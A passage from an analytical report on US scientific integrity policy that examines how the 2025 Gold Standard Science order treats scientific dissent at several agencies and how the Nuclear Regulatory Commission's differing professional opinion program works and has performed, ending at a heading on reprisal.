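"Alternative" is also vague. It could mean a career toxicologist's minority reading of the data, or a theory that an appointee likes but few specialists accept. Staff who left a weak study out of an assessment might be accused of deterring consideration of an alternative opinion. Their best defense would be the weight-of-evidence rule, which requires them to consider relevant studies but lets them give poor ones little weight.

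In *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*, Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025) welcomed OSTP's support for constructive skepticism. The seven experts belong to a National Academies council on research integrity but wrote in their own names. As a safeguard, they proposed that agencies apply the tenets equally to scientific claims and to criticisms of those claims, since anything else would be a double standard. This seems right for the final judgment on a dispute, but it would be too strict as a condition for filing a dissent, because a lone employee who spots an error often has neither the time nor the data for a full reanalysis.

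### Who may judge and correct a violation

Under section 7, each agency head must set up an internal process for evaluating alleged violations of the order and of the agency's other policies on scientific information. A senior appointee is responsible for the process and directs it. The order defines a senior appointee as a presidential appointee, someone performing a presidential appointee's duties, or a non-career member of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top layer of managers. A career official temporarily filling a presidential appointee's post could therefore qualify, but the job will usually go to a political appointee. The order does not require the senior appointee to have scientific training.

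The process must provide for correcting scientific information after a violation, in line with the Information Quality Act, which lets affected people ask agencies to correct what they publish. The appointee may also refer an employee to human resources for discipline if the conduct violates both the order and an agency policy. This condition protects employees less than it seems to, because section 3 requires agencies to write the order's requirements into their policies.

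The appointee "may consult" officials with scientific expertise when setting up the process, but the order neither requires nor forbids scientific advice on particular cases. An agency could comply by letting a panel of career scientists decide each case under the appointee's supervision, or by having the appointee decide alone.

The order makes this process the "sole and exclusive" means of handling such violations unless the law requires another. Inspectors general get their powers from statute, so they should keep them. An integrity office created only by agency policy is in a weaker position. The order also provides no alternative route for complaints about the appointee or the agency head, which Biden's task force had found hardest to address. Nobody can enforce the order in court.

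The rules cover everyone who produces, uses or communicates scientific information, whatever their job, and agencies must hold contractors to them where practicable. In foreign, military, national security and homeland security matters, they apply only as far as the agency head chooses. An agency head can also ask the White House budget office to waive any requirement, which it may do for good cause.

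### The plans of August 2025

Agencies had to submit their plans by August 22, 2025, and OSTP asked for yearly reports starting in September 2026. SPARC, a group that campaigns for open access to research, found in its *GSS Policy Brief* (2025) that agencies had settled on three main strategies, including a common system for measuring adherence to the tenets. HHS (2025) promised to assess adherence, train staff, and update its policies as needed.

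The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research and does very little of its own, was more doubtful about measurement. In *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2025), NSF expected difficulty finding uniform metrics for fields that work in very different ways. For example, some of the research it funds tests hypotheses and some generates them, so a measure of falsifiability would suit some projects better than others.

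In its plan, NSF promised to expand the clauses on "differences of scientific opinion" in its next integrity policy. It called such differences an integral part of the scientific process and encouraged them in the review of grant proposals, but did not describe how an employee would file an objection or who would answer it.

Some of the compliance consisted of relabeling existing practices. In April 2026, the US Geological Survey described its research practices as continuing its "longstanding practice" of gold standard science (USGS 2026). This may well have been true, since the bureau already had careful review procedures, and it suggests that the order changed less there than the fanfare around it implied.

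### Three agencies, three versions

The Justice Department copied the order's three clauses on dissent almost word for word in a policy it adopted on September 8, 2025. The policy also requires staff and contractors who do scientific work to use their best efforts to "employ appropriate and transparent mechanisms" for expressing differing scientific opinions.

Suppose a statistician at the department's Bureau of Justice Statistics believes that a crime estimate rests on a biased sample. Under the policy, the statistician should have a mechanism for raising the disagreement, but the policy does not identify one. It encourages the department's components to write their own supplements, which could provide the details later. For complaints, as opposed to disagreements, the policy follows the order and puts a senior appointee in charge.

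The department also kept a ban on inappropriate influence, which it defined as interference that is dishonest, misleading or contrary to department policy. It exempted good-faith differences of opinion and the reasonable use of science in litigation. It kept "inclusivity" as a hallmark of scientific integrity, though HHS had blamed such language for NIH's withdrawal of its policy. So an agency could carry out the order without dropping its ban on interference or much else from the Biden years.

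The Energy Department produced the firmest wording on dissent. Its July 2025 policy encouraged scientists to share their views but did not carry over the order's clauses on dissent. The department's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), a directive of August 5, 2026, added them. Covered staff "must not suppress or deter consideration of alternative scientific opinions", and they must help "different or dissenting viewpoints" circulate freely. The directive turns what had been an aim for policy writers into a rule that individual managers can break.

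The directive requires access to "a process for raising and resolving scientific integrity concerns" but does not set one out, and its scientific integrity official advises or facilitates. Its list of references includes the department's program for employees' concerns but omits the separate, existing process for differing professional opinions, which would be the obvious place to send a dissenter.

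The directive's ban on suppressing alternative opinions also may not cover contractors, who run 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories. The directive's attachment for contractors requires them to comply with the 2025 policy and the nine tenets but does not repeat the ban. A physicist at one of those laboratories would have to argue that the ban applied through the attachment's general reference to the directive.

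By contrast, NSF's policy of September 1, 2026 dropped the 2024 version's commitment to "prohibit political interference or inappropriate influence" on scientific activities. *Science Agencies Pull 'Political Interference' Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed similar references.

The American Political Science Association's *Statement on the Removal of Language Prohibiting Political Interference in NSF Grants* (2026) called the deletion an "egregious threat" to academic freedom. It attributed the deletion to a proposed White House budget office rule on federal grants, which Congress had temporarily blocked. If that is right, the gold standard order was not the immediate cause. The order did not require the deletion, as the Justice Department's policy shows.

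NSF staff lost some protection in practice, but less than the statement suggests. NSF still describes protection from inappropriate influence as a hallmark of scientific integrity, and its policy covers political appointees. Its *Procedures for Handling Allegations* defines inappropriate influence to include altering, delaying or suppressing findings without a reasonable scientific justification. An employee could still complain that an appointee had suppressed a result, but would have to rely on that definition and a statement of values instead of the plain prohibition that was once available.

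The complaint would then go to the inspector general, who may take the case or pass it to an internal committee. The committee aims to finish within 120 days, but it cannot investigate or ask the complainant for more information. It can only close the case or refer it to another office. The procedures contain no route for differing opinions, so they would not help a program officer who only thought that NSF had misread the evidence.

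### The supporters' case

In the White House's *OSTP Issues Agency Guidance for Gold Standard Science* (2025), OSTP director Michael Kratsios argued that the order would strengthen scientific inquiry and rebuild public trust. Its supporters can point to real weaknesses in published research and to remedies that many reformers already favored, such as sharing data and reporting null results. Some scientists accept part of the criticism. In an article listed in STM's *White House issues guidance on controversial 'Gold Standard Science'*, Holden Thorp, the editor of the journal Science, wrote that "sluggishness and defensiveness" had helped enable the order.

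The order's supporters can point to the most progress on openness. NSF revised its rules on public access and data sharing to match its plan under the order. According to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update (NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 2)*, researchers with awards issued from January 22, 2026 must deposit their publications immediately, without the 12-month delay that NSF used to allow. The order is not solely responsible for this change, because OSTP had told agencies in 2022, under Biden, to end such delays by the close of 2025. NSF's changes on reproducibility are milder. Under its guidance on the order, reviewers "may also take note" of grant proposals that fit the order's principles, but they don't have to.

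The claim to protect minority views has weaker support. The Energy Department's ban on suppressing alternative opinions formally improves protection for its federal employees. The Justice Department has promised a mechanism, and NSF has promised better clauses. None of these texts gives dissenters the independent review and written decision that the NRC provides.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) also promised that officials would no longer manipulate science for political ends. The order covers the crudest cases, since an official who changed or omitted data in reporting research could be guilty of falsification. But without the older policies' bans, it would be harder to catch someone who left the data alone and held a paper back until after a vote in Congress.

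### The critics' case

In *Under President Trump's Direction, Scientific Protections Are Disappearing at Record Speed*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that political appointees now oversee scientific integrity and that nobody is responsible for holding political interference to account. The order's text largely supports this. Section 7 puts a senior appointee in charge of the process, and an employee who suspects that appointee of interference has no other route under the order. Practice can be milder, as at NSF, where complaints go first to the inspector general and a senior career employee serves as the integrity official. But NSF chose this arrangement, and another agency could choose differently.

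The group's criticism of OSTP's guidance is less accurate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *With New Guidance, Trump Administration Deceptively Targets Scientific Integrity* objects that the guidance omits the word "independent" and ignores the role of science in government decisions. But OSTP uses the word several times, about researchers, peer reviewers and the oversight of conflicts of interest, and it wants the use of science in federal decisions to be "beyond reproach". The group's objection is stronger if it means that a scientist can be free of financial conflicts and still have to answer to a politician.

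Officials could also use uncertainty to discount findings they dislike. Every serious study has some uncertainty, so a demand to document it could become an excuse for never acting. The order does not tell agencies to ignore uncertain findings, and an honest error range often helps a regulator. But the order limits extreme assumptions only when they are "overly precautionary". If an agency assumed, too optimistically, that a chemical spill would almost certainly evaporate harmlessly, it would have to be open about how likely that was, but the limit would not apply.

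The order's effect also depends heavily on whether agencies apply the tenets to single studies or to the whole body of evidence. Lupia and colleagues point out that the individual studies linking smoking to lung cancer might not each satisfy all nine tenets, although together they do. An official who wanted to delay a warning could have faulted each study in turn. The weight-of-evidence rule in section 4 should prevent this, since it requires employees to combine the relevant evidence before judging it. If an official ignored that rule, a scientist could allege a violation through the process that the senior appointee directs.

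## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles a differing professional opinion

The NRC's DPO program provides the independent review and written decision that the 2025 order lacks, and it also allows an appeal. Management Directive 10.159, approved by the NRC on July 27, 2023, sets out the rules and includes a detailed handbook. In March 2026 the agency revised the program. The changes it announced concern how it ranks cases by importance and how quickly it decides them. It cut its time goal for a decision from 135 business days to between 11 and 21.

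### Who may file, and about what

Any NRC employee may file a DPO, including supervisors and managers, but commissioners and staff in confidential or policy-making appointments may not. A lawyer representing the agency in a case may not use the program to dispute matters at issue in that case, but a colleague who is not working on it may. Contractors and their subcontractors' staff may file about issues connected with their work for the NRC. If a contract has too little money left to cover preparing a DPO, the contractor can ask the agency for more. Only current employees may appeal, so an engineer who retires while waiting for a decision cannot appeal it.

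The objection must concern an established position, meaning one that appears in a signed and dated memorandum, letter, paper or other approved document in the agency's official records. The approved four-hour battery calculation qualifies. The position can be technical, legal or policy-related, or it can be an administrative one that relates to the agency's mission. The NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2017-005*, for example, concerns recordkeeping in a regional office.

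The program excludes issues that the commissioners are reviewing, matters for union bargaining or a personnel grievance, and questions governed by law or a government-wide regulation. It also excludes any issue that it has already considered, unless the submitter has significant new information. This is a reasonable way to prevent endless refiling, but its effect depends heavily on what counts as new. In the inspector's case, fresh test data on aging batteries would probably count, but a clearer explanation of the old data probably would not.

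### Conversation, form and screening

The inspector should first raise the problem with a supervisor or with the managers responsible for the calculation. The handbook sets no time limit for these talks and does not require anyone to keep notes. An employee must normally hold the talks before filing, but can skip them in extenuating circumstances.

If talking fails, the inspector fills in NRC Form 680, which asks for:

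- the agency's position, when the agency adopted it, and the document that contains it
- the inspector's own view, how it differs, and what the agency could do instead
- the importance of the issue for safety or security, the consequences if the agency does not change its position, and any immediate danger to the public
- a rating of high, medium or low for urgency, safety significance and complexity
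- any connection with a decision pending before the Commission
- the people with whom the inspector has discussed the issue, and roughly when
- the expertise that a panel would need, with the names of possible members in order of preference if the inspector wants to suggest any
- supporting documents and their relevance
- whether the inspector wants management to consider releasing the file to the public

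On the form, the inspector would have to show that the aging assumption was optimistic, explain what losing an hour of battery power could do to the cooling pumps, and propose a remedy. Under the handbook, submitters should write plainly, avoid naming individuals, and leave out anything derogatory. Employees may prepare the form during working hours, but they have to agree on the amount of time with their immediate supervisor, who may hold the opposing view.

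The differing views program manager, who works with the director of the Office of Enforcement, then has 10 business days to screen the submission. The manager can consult the "Tiger Team", a list of specialists from across the agency who can assess an issue quickly, suggest panel members, and advise whether the program has dealt with the issue before. An accepted DPO gets a tracking number, and its subject goes on an internal website.

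The manager may also spend up to 10 business days on rapid resolution, which usually means a meeting between the submitter and the official who would decide the case. If they agree on what to do, the submitter withdraws the DPO and the case ends; otherwise it continues. If the official agrees with the submitter completely, no panel is needed.

For a simple error, this is probably the best outcome, since the inspector could get the calculation corrected in weeks. But the agency keeps the file of a withdrawn DPO for internal use only and leaves it off the DPO website, so inspectors at other plants might never learn that the same assumption had caused trouble before.

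### The panel

A panel normally has three members. The program manager works with the director of enforcement, the deciding official, and the submitter to set it up. One member should come from the submitter's list. Under the 2023 handbook, the submitter can suggest several names in order of preference but cannot insist on the first. The cover page of the 2017 recordkeeping file therefore slightly overstates the submitter's power when it describes this member as "chosen by the employee".

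The panel chair must be a senior executive or senior-level adviser, normally from outside the office that will decide the case. The submitter's immediate supervisor and that supervisor's boss can never chair. No member should have authority over the submitter, and the panel should, "to the extent possible", exclude anyone who helped form the disputed position. The qualification is there because, in a narrow field such as battery aging, the only people who fully understand a calculation may be the ones who worked on it. The agency's top staff manager, the executive director for operations, can approve exceptions to the membership rules.

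The panel meets with the submitter and writes a short summary of the issues, which it sends to the submitter for comment and agreement. The agreed summary limits both the review and any later appeal. If the summary covered only the aging assumption and the inspector later noticed that the pumps drew more power than the calculation allowed, the inspector would normally need to raise the new point in a separate DPO or an informal discussion. If the submitter does not respond within 10 business days, the panel can proceed with its own understanding of the form.

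The panel can then examine records and interview staff. It can also seek advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing body of experts, or from outside the agency, such as from a national laboratory. The submitter's qualifications and motives should play no part in the review. This protects an inspector who has a reputation for being difficult or lacks an advanced degree in electrical engineering.

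The panel has 75 business days to write a report with conclusions and recommendations. The submitter should get a copy.

### The decision and the appeal

The report is not binding. The director of the office or administrator of the region that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision. In the inspector's case, that would probably be the head of the office that had approved the four-hour figure.

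So the NRC assigns the investigation to people who aren't responsible for the disputed position, but leaves the ruling to the director of the office that is. The usual argument for this is that the director has the authority to change the calculation and will have to answer for the result. The director may also have to admit in writing that the office made a mistake. The panel's report makes that admission easier, since the director can cite the advice of three colleagues, and harder to avoid if all three agree with the inspector.

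The decision-maker has 30 business days after receiving the panel's report to issue a decision. The handbook recommends, but does not require, meeting with the submitter first. If the report is incomplete or unclear, the decision-maker can ask the panel in writing for an addendum, with a copy to the submitter. The decision is a memorandum to the submitter that gives the ruling, the reasons and any follow-up actions.

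An employee who is dissatisfied with the decision has 15 business days to appeal on NRC Form 690. The appeal should focus on technical flaws in the decision and cannot raise new issues. It goes to the executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the decision came from an office that reports directly to them. The first decision-maker writes a statement on the contested points. Everyone involved meets at the start, but the employee can ask to meet the appeal decision-maker without the panel or the first decision-maker.

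The appeal is much less structured than the first review. The executive director can handle the appeal in any way that seems appropriate, including by relying on the first panel, and doesn't need to convene a second one. An inspector who thinks the panel misunderstood the battery data therefore has no right to new experts. The appeal decision must again be in writing with reasons, and it is final within the program.

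### The 2023 goals on a calendar

The time goals for the steps between filing and decision add up to 135 business days. The table applies them to a DPO filed on Monday, January 8, 2024, allowing for federal holidays and assuming each step takes its full allotted time.

| Step | Time goal | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Screening ends | 10 business days after filing | January 23 |
| Rapid resolution ends | 10 more | February 6 |
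| Panel in place | 10 more | February 21 |
| Panel reports | 75 more | June 6 |
| Office director or regional administrator decides | 30 more (135 in total) | July 22 |
| Employee appeals | 15 more | August 12 |
| Screening of appeal ends | 5 after the appeal | August 19 |
| First decision-maker's statement | 10 more | September 3 |
| Executive director or Commission decides | 77 after the appeal | December 3 |

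The first decision would take about six and a half months, and the whole process nearly eleven. The panel would use more than half of the time before the first decision.

These timelines are goals, and the handbook allows for some cases to take longer and others to move faster. The director of enforcement must approve any extension for a first decision, with reasons and a new schedule. The executive director approves extensions for appeals and also decides most appeals, so an employee waiting for that decision has little protection against delay.

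### The revision of March 2026

Pressure to change the program came from several sources. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law to speed up the deployment of new reactors, directed the NRC to consider updating the process so that its effects on decisions and schedules would be proportionate to the safety significance of the dissent. The NRC addressed this in *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), a report it sent to Congress in July 2025. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had just held a workshop on the agency's culture that included former commissioners, and devoted part of one session to improving the DPO and concurrence processes. Executive Order 14300, President Trump's order on reforming the NRC, pushed for greater efficiency across the agency.

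Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (March 6, 2026) reported new goals of 11 to 21 business days for a differing professional opinion and 11 to 15 for a non-concurrence, depending on the importance of the issue. A new screening tool ranks each case by safety significance, and more significant cases get more resources. The agency checks at the start whether it has already dealt with the issue. Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else until they finish it, instead of fitting it around their normal jobs.

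The last change is the easiest to defend, because much of the old schedule was presumably waiting time and an employee with a sound objection benefits from a quick answer. Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the agency had been slow to resolve these disputes and that many of them were not very significant for safety. He also said the changes would not make the reviews less thorough.

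The 21-day limit will be difficult to meet in complicated cases. On the 2024 calendar, it would have required a decision by February 7, two weeks before the old deadline for appointing a panel. The battery dispute might fit into that time if the experts only had to check one assumption, but not if they needed new tests or advice from a national laboratory. There is also little evidence that the shorter goals are realistic. The agency tried the new process on two cases and finished them in an average of 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences, which had no panel under the older rules.

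People who disagree about whether a position is correct often also disagree about how much it matters. An office that believes the batteries will last four hours will see less danger in the issue than an inspector who believes they will last three. If the ranking tool starts from the official figure, the case could get fewer resources because the agency has not yet accepted the objection. A good tool would account for what would follow if the dissenter were right.

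Nuclear News did not report any new goal for appeals or any change to the rules on who decides. In 2023 the NRC warned against letting the program become a "schedule-driven process" that ignored the significance and complexity of the issues. The revised program takes significance into account, but its longest goal is less than a third of the time the panel alone used to have.

### Immediate dangers and follow-up

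The NRC can act on a DPO about an immediate danger without waiting for the panel. The submitter indicates on the form whether there is such a danger. If there is, the program manager must alert the relevant managers and, where warranted, the executive director and the commissioners. They then act "as appropriate". The same applies if the DPO could affect a decision that the Commission is about to make.

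Filing does not suspend the disputed position. If the inspector's managers see no urgent danger, the plant can keep relying on the four-hour figure throughout the review. This is the strongest argument for the shorter goals of 2026. Automatic suspension would let any employee halt a license or a safety requirement by filing a form.

If the decision-maker agrees with the employee who submitted the opinion, they issue a separate memorandum that assigns actions to particular people or offices. The responsible office sets the completion dates and must keep the submitter informed, including about delays. Work in another office requires the agreement of that office's director. The 2023 rules set no general deadline for follow-up, so the correction could be slow even after a prompt decision in the submitter's favor. The director of enforcement can report serious or repeated delays to the executive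 director or the Commission.

### Records, release and confidentiality

While a case is open, the NRC restricts the case papers to people who need them. The submitter may discuss the details with colleagues, and at meetings of the agency's advisory committees after coordinating with management. Some of these meetings are open to the public. When the case closes, the program manager assembles a file containing at least the submission, the memorandum that set up the panel, the panel's report, the decision and the papers from any appeal. The agency must keep the file for 30 years, and it posts closed cases on its internal website.

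A submitter who asks for public release can also ask the agency to remove their name from the public version. The official who decided the DPO makes the final decision on which parts to release, with advice from the agency's lawyers, who in some cases must agree. This is awkward because an office director who rejected a panel's advice can also decide whether the public sees that advice. However, anyone can request the file under the Freedom of Information Act, so the agency may still have to release material it declined to release voluntarily.

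Other rules bring DPOs to the attention of particular readers. If a document associated with a DPO goes to the commissioners, staff must enclose the case file, although the covering document need not mention it. If the agency seeks public comment on a document related to a publicly available DPO, the Federal Register notice must refer to the DPO and identify the file. If the issue is relevant to a licensing case before the agency's judges, the decision-maker consults the lawyers about whether to notify the judges.

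Members of Congress can also ask for the files. In a letter dated September 18, 2026, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate subcommittees that fund the NRC, asked for every DPO and non-concurrence about the changes under Executive Order 14300, with management's response to each (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Those changes included 27 rulemakings and a reorganization of the agency. A written dissent gives outsiders something specific to ask for, whether or not the dissenter won.

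If an employee wants to stay anonymous, a manager or the program manager can agree to submit an unsigned DPO on the employee's behalf and pass messages back and forth. The agency does not guarantee anonymity, partly because of requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The employee will also usually have argued the point with managers already, and in a small technical group those managers will easily guess who filed the DPO. A submission from someone nobody can identify falls outside the program, but the agency may refer it to investigators or to its allegations program.

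### The ban on reprisal

The directive forbids managers and coworkers from harassing, intimidating, retaliating against or discriminating against anyone who takes part in a DPO, including panel members. It also forbids discouraging people from using the program. Managers must ensure that performance appraisals do not count participation against an employee. Breaking these rules can lead to discipline.

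An employee who suffers reprisal can go to a supervisor or another manager, use the agency's policy on retaliation for raising safety concerns, file a grievance, or complain to the inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. The NRC also promises contractors that it will not tolerate reprisal, but several of these routes are open only to employees.

Managers may still take personnel actions unrelated to the DPO. Otherwise, an employee could file one to block a justified dismissal. But it is hard to prove whether an action is unrelated when, for example, an inspector receives a poor appraisal for slow work after spending several weeks on a DPO. A written agreement with the supervisor at the start about working time would be useful evidence.

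### The same dispute by two other routes

An electrical engineer assigned to review the draft calculation could have raised the inspector's objection before approval through the non-concurrence process. The engineer would first discuss it informally, then tell the supervisor and the person due to sign the document, and normally submit NRC Form 757 within five business days. Under the NRC's 2020 directive, the senior executive directly above the signer normally oversees the response and appoints a coordinator, who should be neutral, but no panel reviews the objection.

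If the engineer ticks the box requesting a written evaluation, the form must explain what the agency did about the objection and why. Otherwise, the supervisor and the approving executive only have to sign to confirm that they considered the objection, and the public can see the form only by obtaining it under the Freedom of Information Act. An engineer who wants a useful record should therefore request the evaluation.

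Non-concurrence has two advantages over a DPO. First, the agency normally has to address the objection before it issues the calculation, although in rare circumstances the signer may issue it first after consulting the director of enforcement. Second, if the engineer has asked for an evaluation, the completed form goes to everyone else on the sign-off list, and those who have already agreed can withdraw their agreement. A cooling pump specialist who had signed without looking closely at the batteries might well do so.

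If changes to the draft satisfy the engineer and the engineer signs, the official copy of the calculation does not show the disagreement, but the agency keeps the form for as long as it keeps the calculation. If the engineer still objects, the document should show the non-concurrence in the same way it shows the other signatures.

The third route is the NRC's *Open Door Policy* (2015), which lets any employee discuss any work-related concern with any manager, a commissioner, or the chairman without a supervisor's permission. The inspector could do this by email or in person, before or after the calculation is approved, without filling out a form. An employee can also take a safety concern directly to a member of the relevant advisory committee, which will pass it to the responsible director.

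The manager should try to understand the concern, answer questions, help to resolve it where practical, and mention the other routes. Managers normally honor a request for confidentiality unless they need the employee's identity to explain or check the information, or the law requires disclosure. The policy, which also covers personal problems at work, requires no investigation or written answer. According to an internal NRC review, the personnel office manages this policy, while the Office of Enforcement manages DPOs and non-concurrences.

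The open door policy would help the inspector find a senior manager willing to look at the battery figures, but it would be a poor way to prove three years later that someone had raised the problem. The inspector can also use the policy during a DPO.

### What management must answer, and what it may reject

Under the 2023 rules, once the program manager accepts a DPO, management can close the case only by issuing a decision, unless the submitter withdraws. The reasons for the decision must be detailed enough for an independent reader to understand. A memorandum stating only that the agency had full confidence in its four-hour figure would not meet that standard. The employee can challenge the written reasons on appeal, and the case file preserves them with the panel's findings.

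The decision-maker does not have to agree with the differing opinion and can reject all of the panel's recommendations. The handbook sets no standard of proof and does not require the decision-maker to prefer the more cautious figure when the evidence is uncertain. An office director could accept that the batteries might last only three hours and still keep the calculation, perhaps because the plant has a second source of power.

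There are good reasons to let directors depart from a panel's findings. Panels, like dissenters, are sometimes wrong. If their findings were binding, three people chosen for a single case, one of them probably nominated by the dissenter, would have the authority to settle a question of reactor safety. The 2023 handbook requires a director to give reasons for the decision as a whole, so the explanation can be clear and coherent without mentioning the panel's best argument. Without making findings binding, the NRC could require a director who departs from the panel to respond to each of its main findings.

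## What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dissent program has achieved

NRC employees rarely file a differing professional opinion (DPO). They filed 28 between 2004 and late 2014, at an agency that makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year, according to the NRC (2014). Some DPOs have changed decisions, but the agency has published little about how many. Its reviews of the program have mostly examined how long cases take and whether staff are afraid to file.

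### How often staff file

The table gives the counts from the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The 2018 figures run to the end of August.

| Year | DPOs | Non-concurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 12 |
| 2015 | 1 | 13 |
| 2016 | 4 | 22 |
| 2017 | 11 | 16 |
| 2018 (part) | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 23 | 67 |

Non-concurrences were almost three times as common as DPOs, probably because a draft is easier to change than a finished document. It is unclear why DPOs nearly tripled in 2017 while non-concurrences fell.

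Older counts are less reliable. Before the NRC revised the program in 2004, an employee first had to file a differing professional view (DPV) with their own office or region, and could file a DPO with the agency's top management only if that failed. The NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002) reports that a special review panel counted 39 DPVs and 8 DPOs since the previous review in 1994. But auditors who asked for a list of DPOs concluded that the agency had no accurate one, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000). Ten years later, auditors searched the agency's document system for non-concurrences and found 20 forms filed over three years, but thought they had probably missed some.

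Even accurate counts of filings would not show whether the program works. A fall could mean that managers are settling disagreements early or that staff have given up. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) reported that interviewees widely agreed the numbers can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Nobody counts the disagreements that colleagues settle by talking.

The NRC reported that the 28 DPOs had led to 24 decisions and one withdrawal, but not how often the dissenter won, which would be more informative. The 2002 panel came closer to reporting this when it read all 47 case files to find employees who deserved recognition. It picked out 16 cases, but on a second look it dropped three as not significant enough and found that six of the filers had already been properly rewarded. It recommended awards or letters of commendation for the other seven, two of whom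 had changed and improved regulatory decisions.

So roughly a quarter of the filings contributed something that senior colleagues thought worth rewarding. This is a respectable rate for objections that had already failed to persuade a supervisor. The share of useful filings may be higher, since an objection can be worth hearing without winning an award. In 2018 Harrison was still recommending that the agency track which filings had made a positive difference.

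### Earthquakes at Diablo Canyon

The best-known DPO came from Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector (the NRC's lead on-site inspector) at the Diablo Canyon plant on the California coast. In 2008, scientists identified the Shoreline fault less than a mile from the reactors. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, reported in 2011 that the Shoreline and two other nearby faults could shake the site with a peak acceleration of about 0.6 to 0.7 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. One of the earthquakes used in the plant's design had a peak acceleration of 0.4 g.

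The company did not think this made the plant unsafe, because the new estimates were below the peak acceleration of 0.75 g it had also analyzed, for a larger earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri.

Peck thought the company was using the wrong benchmark. Peck read the license as requiring the company to prove, by strict methods, that the reactors could shut down safely in the 0.4 g earthquake. The Hosgri analysis used more lenient methods and assumptions, so passing it did not prove that the equipment would pass the stricter test at the new, higher levels of shaking. Peck argued that the reactors should not run until the company proved that the equipment would pass or the NRC amended the license.

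Peck filed a non-concurrence on an inspection report in 2012 and a DPO in July 2013. The panel did not accept that the plant was breaching its license, and saw no immediate danger, because the Hosgri analysis covered the expected shaking. The director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation ruled against Peck in May 2014. The executive director for operations rejected Peck's appeal in September, about 14 months after Peck filed the DPO. The reactors kept running, and the new information about the faults went into a reassessment of earthquake risk that the NRC had ordered from all US plants after the Fukushima disaster.

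The two sides disagreed mainly about what the license required the owner to prove, and much less about how hard the ground might shake. A panel of engineers can settle a question about shaking with calculations, but what a license requires is partly a legal question. The NRC also had a large stake in the answer, since agreeing with Peck would have meant admitting that it had let two reactors run for years without the required proof. That doesn't show that the panel was wrong, but it's the kind of case in which an outsider would most want a judge from outside the agency.

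Peck did get a detailed written answer and a public record. The press reported on the DPO in August 2014, while the appeal was still open. After deciding the appeal, the NRC released the case file, so readers could compare the agency's reasoning with Peck's.

### When the panel agreed

After a June 2017 inspection of the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska, the NRC cited the plant for five violations. An NRC employee filed a differing professional opinion arguing that the owner had not violated any regulatory requirement because none applied to the five issues. A three-person panel agreed that the agency had lacked justification for the citations, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*.

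This dissenter thought the NRC had been too strict. The dissent procedure can protect a company from a citation that has no basis in the rules, although critics of the program often picture a cautious engineer using it to hold up a reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which more often accuses the NRC of being too lax, sided with the dissenter.

The inspector general's 2000 report describes another reversal, which is good evidence that the choice of panel matters. The members of the DPV panel that rejected an employee's view all reported to a director who disagreed with the employee. The employee then filed a DPO, and a new panel, whose members did not report to that director, reversed the decision. The auditors recommended keeping people with authority over the submitter off panels as far as possible, which is now a program rule.

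Successful dissents did not always lead to change. In one case, a panel rejected an employee's technical point but found flaws in how the agency ran the program concerned. The office director accepted the panel's recommendations and sent them to a division director, who ignored them. In another, an engineer filed a differing professional opinion claiming that an agency position rested on incorrect information. One panel member had to review his or her own calculations. The panel reported in 1991, and the engineer received a decision in 1994. When the auditors reviewed the case in 2000, the agency still had not worked out how to implement the decision, and the engineer had left, blaming a hostile atmosphere after the filing.

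### Slow cases and confused participants

The 2000 report drew on interviews with 59 people involved in DPVs and DPOs, including 27 who had filed one, and on five years of files. Of the 21 filers who had an opinion on the program's effectiveness, 11 thought it ineffective. Only nine of the 27 felt that the agency had directly addressed their issue. Yet 18 said they would use the program again, and only three said they never would. Many filers seem to have valued being able to object formally even when they disliked the answer.

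The NRC aimed to finish a differing professional view (DPV) in 49 days, but only one of the seven offices examined met its milestones, and average times ranged from 45 to 198 days. Differing professional opinions (DPOs) took about 200 days on average, excluding the two slowest cases, one of which had been open for six years. Including both would have raised the average to more than 900 days. Only five filers said anyone had told them about a delay.

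William Travers, then executive director for operations, agreed with most of the recommendations but objected to the word "resolve". Travers argued that the process was meant to ensure disclosure, not consensus, so the agency should judge it by whether the disclosure was accurate, complete and timely rather than by whether submitters liked the result. This is a fair point about satisfaction surveys, since people whose objections are rejected tend to rate the process lower. But the auditors had also found late decisions and missing files, which fall short of Travers's own criteria of timeliness and completeness.

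The 2002 panel interviewed 19 filers and members of past panels, and also senior managers. It did not survey the wider staff again because it thought the inspector general had already captured their views. Its agreement with the audit about the agency's climate is therefore only partly independent. The panel recommended a single program manager, an end to the DPV stage, and a goal of 120 calendar days for each case. A consultant surveyed about 20 other federal agencies for the panel and found that their programs were less formal than the NRC's. The Department of Energy had modeled its process on the NRC's.

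Non-concurrence, which the agency introduced for all its offices in 2006, had different problems. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) drew on interviews with 43 people: 17 who had filed, 14 responsible for the disputed documents, and 12 who had to sign them. The auditors judged the process a valuable tool that generally worked as intended, but 30 of the 43 misunderstood their own rights or duties. Some filers did not know they could ask to come off the sign-off list, and some managers filled in the dissenter's form themselves. The directive was still an interim version after almost four years. The whole differing views program had a budget of $3,000 that year, plus the time of one and a half employees.

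### Reprisal and the fear of it

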